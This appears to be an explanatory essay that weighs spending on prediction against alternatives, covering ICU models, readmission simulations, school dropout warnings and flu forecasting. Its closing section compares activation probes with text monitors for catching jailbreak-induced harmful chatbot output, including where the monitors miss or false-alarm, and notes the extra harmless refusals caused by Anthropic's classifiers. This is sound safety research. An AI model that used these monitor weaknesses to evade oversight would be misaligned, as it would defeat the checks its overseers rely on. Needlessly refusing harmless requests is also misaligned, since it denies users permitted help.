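The study closest to a direct comparison with admission data is *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2025), which covered 2,278 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest at one American hospital. Its baseline model used the time since the arrest and facts from the first six hours, such as age, the heart rhythm at the time of the arrest and a neurological examination. A second model added hourly blood pressure and the doses of drugs that raise it. A third version used the second model for a patient only when the new data changed the predicted risk by more than a set amount, and otherwise used the baseline.

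Accuracy here is a version of the AUC for events that happen over time.

| Outcome | Hours since arrest | First six hours only | Plus blood pressure data | Choosing per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking up | 6 | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.924 |
| | 48 | 0.892 | 0.745 | 0.884 |
| Death despite full treatment | 6 | 0.777 | 0.815 | 0.842 |
| | 48 | 0.809 | 0.754 | 0.826 |
| Death after doctors withdrew treatment | 6 | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.808 |
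| | 48 | 0.856 | 0.748 | 0.855 |

Adding blood pressure improved predictions of only one outcome, death despite full treatment. This makes medical sense, since these patients' bodies fail even with support, whereas waking up depends on the brain. By 48 hours the gain had shrunk from 0.065 to 0.016, less than the variation between repeated runs of the experiment.

For the other two outcomes, adding the data for every patient made predictions worse by 0.07 or more. A model trained on noisy data may not learn to ignore a useless input, though in principle it could. Shen and colleagues add that blood pressure in intensive care changes from hour to hour and reflects treatment, so a brief drop may be weak evidence about the brain. Choosing for each patient whether to add the data mostly undid the harm, but for predicting waking it was still no better than using the first six hours alone.

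Shen and colleagues also report that the new data changed the predicted risk of death most for patients who had moved in response to pain at the first examination, and least for those with the most severe brain injury. This makes sense, because a risk that is already very high can't rise much further. But a bigger change doesn't necessarily make the prediction more accurate, and they did not report accuracy separately for these groups. Collecting the data costs almost nothing extra, because intensive care units record blood pressure anyway.

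*DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) shows how the value of waiting for more data depends on the measure used. The model is a neural network that predicts death from intensive care records and updates its prediction as new data arrives. Guo tested it with different lengths of history.

| Hours of data | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 42% | 88% |
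| 12 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 68% | 89% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 79% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 80% | 79% |
| 96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 72% | 86% |

The third column is roughly the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. It keeps rising until 24 to 48 hours, while the AUC stops improving after about 12. This can happen because most patients survive (the reported accuracies imply that about 12% in this test died), so lowering the false-positive rate by a few percentage points barely changes the AUC but removes a large share of the false alarms.

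At these alarm levels, using 48 hours of data instead of 4 removes about 122 false alarms per 1,000 patients but also loses about 11 true ones. This is a net gain of about three true positives at a threshold of 10%, but a net loss of about four at a threshold of 5%. The calculation does not account for the extra 44 hours of waiting, during which some patients may die.

The shape of this curve is more believable than its height. Under the protocol of earlier studies, the same model had an AUC of 0.89, and gradient boosting, a simpler method, had 0.85. Guo also tested the finished model with one kind of input removed. Removing procedures, such as putting a patient on a ventilator, cut sensitivity from 90% to 60%. Removing the bedside measurements, including vital signs, cut it by one percentage point. Other inputs may partly make up for the missing vital signs, but the model seems to learn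 most from what doctors have already decided to do, so these results give little reason to buy more sensors.

### A nurse who comes on Mondays

A prediction is useful only if it arrives while someone can act on it. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) estimates the effect of this timing using 19,331 surgical admissions at a UCLA hospital. About 5% of the patients were readmitted through the emergency department within 30 days. The simulation assumes that a staff member sees the eight available patients with the highest predicted risk each working day and prevents one in ten of the readmissions those patients would otherwise have had.

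Two of the four models compared, LACE and HOSPITAL, are simple scores that require the patient's length of stay, so they are available only on the day of discharge. The other two are regressions available from the end of surgery, and one of them also uses laboratory results.

| | AUC | Readmissions foreseen, Mondays only | Net saving, Mondays only | Readmissions foreseen, Monday to Friday | Net saving, Monday to Friday |
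|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 258 | $302,000 | 672 | $524,000 |
| Regression without | 0.728 | 155 | $151,000 | 502 | $273,000 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | $59,000 | 456 | $208,000 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | $53,000 | 437 | $181,000 |

(The savings are over 847 days.)

LACE has a slightly higher AUC than the regression without laboratory results, but on a Monday-only schedule it flags 64 fewer readmissions in advance. LACE needs the discharge date, so a patient who goes home on a Tuesday never appears on its list. With staff on duty five days a week, the gap narrows to 46. A hospital that compared these two models by AUC would choose the wrong one. The easiest way to improve LACE would be to remove its need for the discharge date.

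As staffing grows, the number of extra readmissions foreseen with the laboratory results rises from 103 to 170, and the extra saving rises from $151,000 to $251,000, or from about $8 to $13 per admission. Mišić and colleagues stress that the advantage shrinks in percentage terms, from 66% more readmissions foreseen to 34%, but the dollar figure is more useful to a buyer. The simulation leaves out the cost of obtaining the data and running the algorithm, so $8 to $13 per admission is the most the hospital could pay for them without losing money.

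The results in the table assume that seeing patients prevents 10% of their readmissions. If it prevented only 5%, LACE and HOSPITAL would lose money on every schedule. With Monday visits, the best model breaks even if the visits prevent 2% of readmissions, while the two simple scores need nearly 6%. UCLA had no such programme, so the true figure was unknown. Mišić and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 18% from other programmes, which covers many kinds of patient and treatment.

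### Do patients do better?

The Dutch hospital had introduced its wearable monitors in 2018, and Peelen and colleagues report that admissions to intensive care then fell by 36%. Nurses were still using the periodic score at the time. If the monitors caused the decrease, they did so by showing staff readings and trends, without any minute-by-minute alarm. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the monitors' effect from the effects of other changes on those wards.

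*Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* (2025) cites a study of surgical patients that paired monitored patients with similar unmonitored ones. The monitored patients had lower odds of death and of admission to intensive care. But pairing can only balance recorded differences between patients, and the reason a patient was or wasn't monitored often isn't recorded.

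Random assignment avoids these problems, and the randomized trial in *Enhancing discharge decision-making through continuous monitoring in an acute admission ward* (2024) found no significant benefit. It assigned 400 patients to usual care, or to usual care plus a wearable sensor whose readings doctors could consult on their daily rounds. The aim was to send more patients home safely. Doctors sent 33.2% of the sensor group home safely, compared with 30.8% of the control group (p = 0.62), and the investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Length of stay, intensive care admissions and emergency calls did not differ significantly either.

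This counts against using sensors to speed up discharge. It is weaker evidence on whether they prevent deaths, which are too rare to assess reliably with 400 patients. Even for safe discharge, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points worse to 12 points better. The sensors also had no effect unless a doctor chose to look at the data. Dong and Yang (2026), in *From perception to response*, argue that the value of continuous monitoring depends on whether the data lead to a timely response that staff can sustain.

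Accuracy studies can't settle this question, because the outcome being predicted depends partly on what staff do. If an alarm brings a nurse who treats the patient in time, the patient never goes to intensive care, and the study counts the alarm as false. If an alarm leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care who would have recovered anyway, the study counts it as correct. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, emergency nurses at four of the seven campuses were already receiving alerts on their phones, so both errors could have occurred.

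A trial large enough to choose between two good models is usually impractical. Suppose that in the invented hospital, responding to an alarm prevents one deterioration in ten. Replacing the admission model with the streaming model would then lower the deterioration rate from 47.0 to 46.5 per 1,000 patients. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 2.8 million patients in each group. Comparing the streaming model with no alarms at all would need about 59,000 in each.

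A hospital can reduce the second number by randomising only the patients the model flags and showing the nurse the alarm for half of them. About 15,000 flagged patients, out of some 72,000 admissions, would be enough because the trial would exclude patients the alarm could not affect. The trial would measure how much responding to an alarm helps. The hospital could then combine that result with an ordinary accuracy comparison to estimate the benefit of a better model that catches more patients, provided that responding helps those additional patients as much as it helps the patients in the trial.

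## Would the money do more good if it were not spent on prediction?

Even if a trial of this kind showed that the streaming model was worth its price, the hospital might do more good by spending the money on nurses. Suppose the invented hospital has 10,000 patients a year and its nurses can answer only 100 alarms per 1,000 patients. At that limit, the streaming model finds 40 more deteriorating patients a year than the admission model. It costs $220,000 a year, or $5,500 for each extra patient found. With more nurses, the hospital could respond to another 1,200 of the patients flagged by the admission model, 130 of whom deteriorate. If each extra visit costs $100, the total is $120,000, or about $920 per patient found. Hiring nurses is the better choice unless each visit costs about $600 or more.

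The opportunity cost of spending money on prediction is what that money would have achieved in its best alternative use. Researchers have studied this cost mostly in public services, where agencies use predictions to decide who gets a limited number of places in tutoring, job support or cash programmes.

### Thousands of variables against four

Better predictions about people's lives may be impossible to get, however much money is spent. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, material hardship and eviction. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the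 teams had 12,942 variables, collected by the time the child was nine from interviews with parents, teachers and children and from tests in the home. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half.

The organisers scored entries by R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. This is the same as the forecasters' skill score with the average as the reference. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The benchmark was an ordinary regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others.

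The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they all had trouble predicting outcomes for the same families. A better algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much, though different data might have. The organisers had removed all information about where the families lived to protect their privacy, and location mattered a great deal in Wisconsin's schools.

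### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It uses over 40 facts about the pupil and the school, such as test scores, attendance, family income and the size of the year group. Every year the department retrains a combination of decision-tree models on data from earlier pupils whose outcomes it knows. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools receive a list of their pupils twice a year, with each pupil marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

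*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% with a yellow label and just under 70% with a red one. The AUC was 0.80. The scores were too pessimistic for everyone, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the typical score was about 0.35 for White pupils and 0.6 for others. A school that helped pupils in order, starting with the lowest score, would therefore reach White pupils before others at the same risk.

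Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of the cut-offs between colours, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The system gives a red label when the score plus a margin of about 0.03 is below 0.785, so a pupil who scores 0.754 gets a red label and a similar pupil who scores 0.756 gets a yellow one. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the likely reason is what schools did about the label. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, a red label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These intervals are so wide that, after nearly a decade of use, the labels might have helped thousands of pupils or none.

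Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed scores for individual pupils. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, so the second model gives every pupil in the same environment the same score. The state's system gives red labels to about 11% of pupils, so they compared the 11% at highest risk under each model, using pupils not included in the training data.

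| The 11% at highest predicted risk | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores (standard deviations below the mean) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

School data do this well because Wisconsin is highly segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all pupils who leave without a diploma.

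Perdomo and colleagues argue that the gap between 61% and 68% makes no difference to the result if tutoring raises every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, so tutoring 11% of them, or 7,150 pupils, would produce about 360 more graduates whichever model chose them.

The argument depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. Suppose instead that help prevents one in ten failures to graduate, whoever the pupil is. Choosing pupils by individual data would then produce about 279 more graduates, and choosing them by school data about 229. To make up the difference of 50 using school data, the state would have to help at least 1,560 more pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, but even their estimate for the whole state can't rule out zero, so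 differences within the state would be hard to detect. They also suggest that the pupils chosen by school data, who attend more often and have better scores, may respond better to help. That is possible, and it would favour school data.

School-level data are simpler to collect, and they allow help that goes to a whole school, such as smaller classes. The saving may be small, though, since schools record attendance and test scores anyway.

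### A better model or more places?

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned this choice into a general measure, the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from helping slightly more people / gain from slightly better prediction

An agency should add places rather than improve its predictions if the cost of the places, divided by the cost of the better prediction, is less than the ratio of their benefits. In Perdomo's simplest model, where the benefit of help follows a bell curve across people, this ratio is the square root of the share of variance that the predictor explains, divided by the share of people the agency can help. If a predictor explains 4% of the variance and the programme has room for 5% of people, the ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4, so the agency should add places if they cost less than four times as much as the better prediction.

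Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, adapted the ratio for agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. If need and predicted need both follow a bell curve, the share of those people that the agency reaches is

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here α is the share of people the agency can help, and β is the share it wants to reach. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and Φ₂ is the chance that two correlated bell-curve measurements both fall below given positions. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 jobseekers face very long unemployment and the agency has 150 places.

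| | Places | R² | People reached, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 150 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Current model | 150 | 0.15 | 48.2 |
| Better model | 150 | 0.20 | 53.1 |
| Current model, more places | 200 | 0.15 | 59.8 |

Raising R² by five points reaches 4.9 more people, while raising capacity by five points reaches 11.6 more, or 2.4 times as many. If a place costs $1,000, the 50 extra places cost $50,000. The better model is then a better use of money than the extra places only if it costs less than about $21,000, or $21 for each jobseeker it scores.

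The current model was a much better investment than the next improvement would be. Without it, the agency would need 321 places to reach 48 people, so the first 15 points of R² save 171 places. The next five would save about 20. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it helps most when an agency knows almost nothing, and again when the predictions are almost perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. Most programmes operate between these extremes, where adding places usually does more good than improving predictions.

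They tested this on German records of 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. About 15% lasted more than a year, which is Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. Their model, a combination of many decision trees, had an R² of 0.15. An agency that used it to select 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed. To reach three quarters of them, it would have to select about 40% of jobseekers.

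Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared ten extra points of capacity with ten extra points of R². For an agency that had been choosing at random, prediction was the better investment once the agency could help at least 10% of jobseekers. For an agency that already had the model, extra capacity was still the better investment at larger capacities. They also tried a single decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on a sheet of paper. It lowered the share of at-risk people reached by only 1% to 8%, depending on capacity, and an agency could make up the difference by adding places.

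The comparison assumes that better prediction reduces every error by the same proportion, but a real new source of data could improve predictions far more for some people than for others. Perdomo's results also apply only to help that benefits most recipients. An invasive medical test can harm healthy people, and a false alarm interrupts someone who was fine. In such cases, better prediction is valuable partly because it spares these people, and the ratio leaves out that benefit.

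### A flu forecast against last month's figures

The cheapest alternative to a forecasting model may be a number that someone else already publishes. In 2008, Google began estimating flu levels from what people typed into its search engine, through a service called Google Flu Trends. Google designed it to anticipate reports from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Those reports come out with a delay, while search data is available almost immediately.

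By early 2013, Google's flu estimates were more than double the CDC's figures. Lazer and Kennedy (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that repeating a CDC figure from three weeks earlier would have been more accurate. A follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, adds that the errors varied with the season and that one period's error helped to predict the next. Google could have corrected much of this error cheaply by checking its estimates against each new CDC report.

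Early success would not have warned a buyer that Google Flu Trends could later fail. In an extract published as infoDOCKET's *What We Can Learn From the Epic Failure of Google Flu Trends* (2015), the researchers describe the service as doing well for two or three years at a time and then failing badly.

Combining the searches with the delayed CDC data, and recalibrating as new reports came in, gave substantially better estimates than either source alone. But the combination only works if doctors keep reporting, so an agency that uses the searches must still pay for the official figures. An agency that wants earlier warning should also ask what it would cost to get doctors' reports sooner. Vice quotes Lazer as writing that a simple model based on lagged figures does so well that it leaves little room for improvement.

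### In defence of individual data

Selecting pupils by school averages can miss some who need help. In the Wisconsin comparison, 10% of pupils had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating but were left out of the high-risk group selected using school-level data. Most were struggling pupils in better schools. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have fewer pupils at risk and more staff time for each. That may often be true, but a counsellor still has to notice that a pupil needs help.

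Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, found individual data useful in another segregated place, St. Louis. They simulated caseworkers who visit tenants before a landlord files for eviction. With a risk score for each property, the caseworkers reached 8.5% more eviction-prone properties in the same time than by covering whole neighbourhoods, and 28% more than by visiting buildings with recent evictions. Adding neighbourhood data to past eviction records raised the score's AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 and improved the outreach considerably. Adding owner data raised the AUC further, to 0.89, but improved the outreach little.

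These results are closer to Wisconsin's than they look. In Wisconsin, individual data put 22% more future non-graduates on the list (39% of the group instead of 32%), a larger gain than 8.5%. The two studies differ mainly in how they value reaching the right person. The St. Louis study counts every extra property as a success, while Perdomo and colleagues assume that a pupil at slightly lower risk benefits just as much from help. Neither study measured how the benefit varies with risk.

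Whether it is better to target individuals also depends on how help is delivered. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) responds to a 2024 model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt in which targeting individuals is better only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is large. That model assumes that only individual targeting incurs the cost of finding people, and that even untargeted help skips those known to be well off. But a caseworker who covers a whole neighbourhood can't skip anyone, and spends most of the day visiting homes where nobody is at risk. The 2025 paper also finds that eviction risk in St. Louis is spread more widely across neighbourhoods than the city's segregation would suggest.

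Whether an agency should buy more data can also depend on how it values its results. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash programme using data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme can spend $13 to survey a household and estimate how poor it is, or give a household $100 (both amounts adjusted for local prices). They started from a typical programme, which has survey data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme already divides its money well and should expand surveys and payments together.

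The answer changes if a dollar counts for more when the recipient is poorer. On the paper's scale, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000, although both are poor. Under this assumption, the programme should shift money from payments to surveys, and a new programme should spend much of its early budget on data. With survey coverage fixed at 20%, the typical programme could also do better by giving larger payments to fewer households. The best alternative to spending on prediction may therefore be improving the help households receive, which the prediction-access ratio doesn't measure.

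The same paper examines German jobseekers again, using newer records, and finds that most of the gain from prediction comes from data on their past dealings with the employment agency. Other data, including some that require linking official registers, add comparatively little. A simple rule based on past unemployment may be enough.

Defenders of prediction also point out that its cost per person falls with scale, while each extra place costs about as much as the last. In the jobseeker example, a better model that costs a flat $500,000 a year is better value than extra places once the agency handles about 24,000 people a year. Small agencies can share the cost. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes that school districts with too few past pupils to train a model can use other districts' data. But while the cost per person falls with scale for software, it doesn't for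 data that someone has to collect from each person. If the better model also needed a $13 questionnaire, the agency would have to handle about 61,000 people a year. Perdomo expects improvements in social prediction to come mainly from collecting more facts about people, so the cost per person may not fall much.

The last defence is that a prediction can be good even if nobody uses it well. Only about two thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged on to see the scores at least once a year, and the estimates of the labels' effect exclude the rest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidance on how to act on a score and kept no systematic record of what they did. The disappointing result may therefore reflect what schools did with the scores. In an American trial with 73 schools, about half of which adopted an early warning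 system, chronic absence fell slightly within a year, though Perdomo and colleagues note that suspensions and low grades did not change.

This is a fair defence of the model but a poor reason to spend more on improving it. If schools don't know what to do when a pupil is labelled red, making the label more accurate won't solve that problem. Any extra money should probably go to counsellors, or to a record of which pupils got which kind of help. Wisconsin ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without such a record, so it can't tell which kinds of help worked.

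## Do costly monitors of AI conversations catch more than cheap ones?

Costly monitors usually catch slightly more, and some also raise far fewer false alarms. Unlike a hospital or a school, a company that runs a chatbot pays nothing to collect data, because the conversations are already on its servers. It pays for the computation needed to run the monitor and for the consequences of false alarms.

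### How the two kinds of monitor work

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, which the model uses to choose its next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input before they are discarded. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk, so it is a weighted sum like those that Dawes and Hand studied. Engineers need conversations already labelled harmful or harmless to find the weights.

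A conversation has hundreds of tokens, and a probe has to combine them. A mean probe averages the activations over the whole text. A last-token probe uses only the final token. A rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. An attention probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. It needs no access to the model it monitors, but it has to pass every token through all of its own layers.

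Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, estimate the cost of each by counting arithmetic operations. Let L be the number of tokens, H the length of the list of activations and P the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the text monitor:

mean probe ≈ LH + 2H

text monitor ≈ 2PL

The mean probe adds up one list of activations per token and then computes one weighted sum of the result. The text monitor uses each of its parameters about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. With 500 tokens, 5,120 activations per token and a text monitor of 4 billion parameters, the probe needs about 2.6 million operations and the text monitor needs about 4 trillion, roughly 1.6 million times as many.

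This ratio is a poor guide to how much money a company would save. The model that Guan and colleagues wanted to protect has 32 billion parameters, so by the same formula it needs about 32 trillion operations to process those 500 tokens. The text monitor adds an eighth to that, and the probe adds practically nothing. A company that replaces the text monitor with the probe therefore saves computation equal to about 12.5% of what the model uses. The saving would still be about 12.5% if the probe needed a thousand times as much computation.

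### The same responses, read both ways

Guan and colleagues tested four probes and two text monitors on the same responses. They attacked the 32-billion-parameter model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and kept 829 responses for testing, 346 of them harmful. The probes and the first text monitor, which has 7 billion parameters, each learned from 20,000 labelled examples from the same source. The second text monitor, Qwen3Guard, is a ready-made model with 4 billion parameters.

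| | AUC, complete response | Caught during writing | Median point of first alarm | False alarms during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Text monitor, 7 billion | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

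The last three columns come from a test in which each monitor rescored the response every 32 characters, as if the model were still writing it. The point of first alarm is the share of the response written when the monitor first raised an alarm, counting only the harmful responses it caught.

On complete responses, both text monitors did better than every probe. While responses were still being written, Qwen3Guard caught the most and caught it earliest, but the rolling probe was close behind. The rolling probe raised 3 false alarms on 172 safe responses and Qwen3Guard raised 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Guan and colleagues warn that an early alarm may still come after the first harmful sentence.

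The 7-billion-parameter monitor had an AUC of 0.995 on complete responses but caught only 57.5% of harmful responses while they were being written, fewer than any probe. It was trained on complete responses, which may be why it did poorly on partial ones. A company that wants to stop harmful answers partway through would choose the wrong monitor if it relied on this AUC.

Response length may partly explain the high AUCs. A model that resists a jailbreak often writes a short refusal, while harmful answers tend to be long, so a baseline that only counts characters might do quite well on these data. Anyone who repeats the test should include such a baseline.

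A static baseline that reads only the user's request did badly in another of the paper's experiments, which used 1,250 responses from a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some of the requests had produced both safe and harmful responses, and a monitor has to read what the model produces to tell these apart. Given only the request, the two text monitors had AUCs of 0.495 and 0.513, about the same as guessing. Given the request and the written reasoning, but not the answer, they reached 0.672 and 0.649. The best probe reached 0.696 using activations over the same material.

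### From AUC to false alarms

Two monitors with similar AUCs, 0.982 and 0.995, flagged safe responses at very different rates. Guan and colleagues set each monitor's alarm level on a separate set of responses, aiming to flag 1% of safe ones. In the test, the mean probe flagged 3.9% of safe responses and the 7-billion-parameter text monitor flagged 0.2%.

Suppose that 100 of every million exchanges are harmful (an invented figure) and that these rates hold.

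| Per million exchanges | Harmful ones caught (of 100) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90 | 39,000 | 0.2% |
| Rolling probe | 93 | 68,000 | 0.1% |
| Text monitor, 7 billion | 93 | 2,000 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 95 | 21,000 | 0.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter monitor catches three more harmful exchanges than the mean probe and raises 37,000 fewer false alarms. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, this saves over 600 hours of work.

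The computation can cost far less than dealing with the false alarms it prevents. To read a million exchanges of 500 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter monitor needs about 7 million trillion operations. On a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour (again invented), that takes about five hours and costs roughly $15. A real system would use its chips less efficiently, but even at a hundred times that price, the text monitor would pay for itself if each false alarm cost more than four cents to deal with.

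Baker's approximation gives a similar result. At this base rate, the gap in AUC means the company has to run the text monitor on at least 173,000 exchanges to gain one net true positive. Reading 173,000 exchanges costs under $3 at the first price and about $260 at the second. A hospital would reject a test that had to be run that many times for one net true positive, but these costs are low if a true positive means stopping serious harm.

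The exact figures are not very reliable. Guan and colleagues set the alarm levels using only 51 safe responses, so one false alarm was 2% and a target of 1% was impossible to hit. The text monitor's 0.2% is one false alarm among 483 safe test responses, and its true rate could be as high as 1.1%, or about 11,000 false alarms per million safe responses. The mean probe's true rate could be between 2.4% and 6.1%. The text monitor still performs better, but part of the gap comes from where the alarm levels were set and would shrink if the probe's level were higher. Companies have plenty of harmless conversations, so they can set the level far more precisely. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% from about 100 false alarms, they need 100,000 harmless conversations.

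Test data like these also differ from real traffic. More than 40% of the responses were harmful, and even the safe ones were answers to attacks. Ordinary questions about recipes and spreadsheets are probably easier to recognize as safe, which would lower every number in the false-alarm column. But real traffic also includes long documents, unusual languages and subjects that tests leave out.

### Asking the model

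A probe takes little compute to run but some work to build, because somebody has to label the training examples. The simplest monitor to build needs no labeled examples. A company can show the conversation to a language model and ask, for example, whether it contains violence.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI compared asking a model directly with using several kinds of probe in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Their tasks included finding harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled by hand. They call asking the model a reasonable baseline when computation isn't limited, but found that probes could do substantially better given enough training data. When enough computation is available, they recommend asking the model the question, then applying a probe to its activations at that point instead of relying on its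 answer. This method needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe.

Asking a model whether a conversation is harmful requires an extra pass through the model, and the compute this takes depends on where the question appears. The model has to reprocess the whole conversation for every category of harm if the question comes first, but it can process the conversation once and reuse that work if the question comes only at the end. For a conversation of 500 tokens and ten questions of 30 tokens each, putting the questions at the end reduces the total from 5,300 tokens to 800. Even then, the monitor processes more text than the conversation contains, so a large model can use more compute than a small text monitor.

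So the simplest monitor may not be the cheapest. A company with no labelled examples of a new kind of harm would sensibly start by prompting a model to look for it. Once it has collected enough examples, it can train a probe and stop paying for the extra pass.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

A company can use both monitors in a cascade. The probe scores every conversation, and only some go on to the text monitor. The average cost is c₁ + s × c₂, as worked out for hospital tests.

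*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared cheap probes with costlier text monitors at detecting conversations in which a bad answer could do real damage, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read activations from a model with 70 billion parameters and were trained on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On six outside data sets, including medical dialogues and complaints about mental health, their average AUC was above 0.91, about as good as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger text monitors did better, especially at the low false-positive rates that matter most in practice. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%.

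In the cascade, the text monitor read only the conversations the probe was least certain about, and the final score was the average of their two scores. The cascade typically performed as well as the text monitor alone, at a half to a third of the cost. For example, an 8-billion-parameter monitor that read 40% of the conversations did as well as the same monitor reading all of them. The cascade also did better than the probe alone when the text monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No cascade beat the strongest text monitor, the 70-billion-parameter model, but some came close at a fraction of its cost.

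The saving could be larger in real use, but with a different rule for choosing which conversations to send on. McKenzie and colleagues sent on those whose probe scores were closest to the median. That works when half the cases are high-stakes, as in their data, because the median then lies near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, those near the median are ordinary, so the company should send on the ones with the highest scores, and it might need to send on only a few per cent.

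Their test was also easier than real traffic in one way, because GPT-4o labelled the test data as well and they discarded cases it found ambiguous. In their checks, people mostly agreed with its labels.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a cascade that doesn't need a second language model. The classifier starts as an ordinary probe. If its probability is close to 50%, it adds a second term that takes account of pairs of activations, then a third for groups of three, and so on until the probability is no longer close to 50% or there are no more terms to add. On some models, a classifier with the extra terms was up to 10% more accurate than a plain probe at recognising particular kinds of harmful request. Stopping early worked about as well as using every term and took little more computation than the plain probe.

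However, the rule stops at the same level of confidence whether it judges a conversation harmful or harmless. It should stop when more computation couldn't change the decision, by the same reasoning that applied to hospital tests. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold probability of harm is 1%, so the cases worth a second look are near 1% rather than 50%.

### What Anthropic's monitors cost in use

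Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published costs for several generations of monitors on its own traffic. The monitors, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is allowed.

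According to Anthropic, the first version, from 2025, cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. But it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

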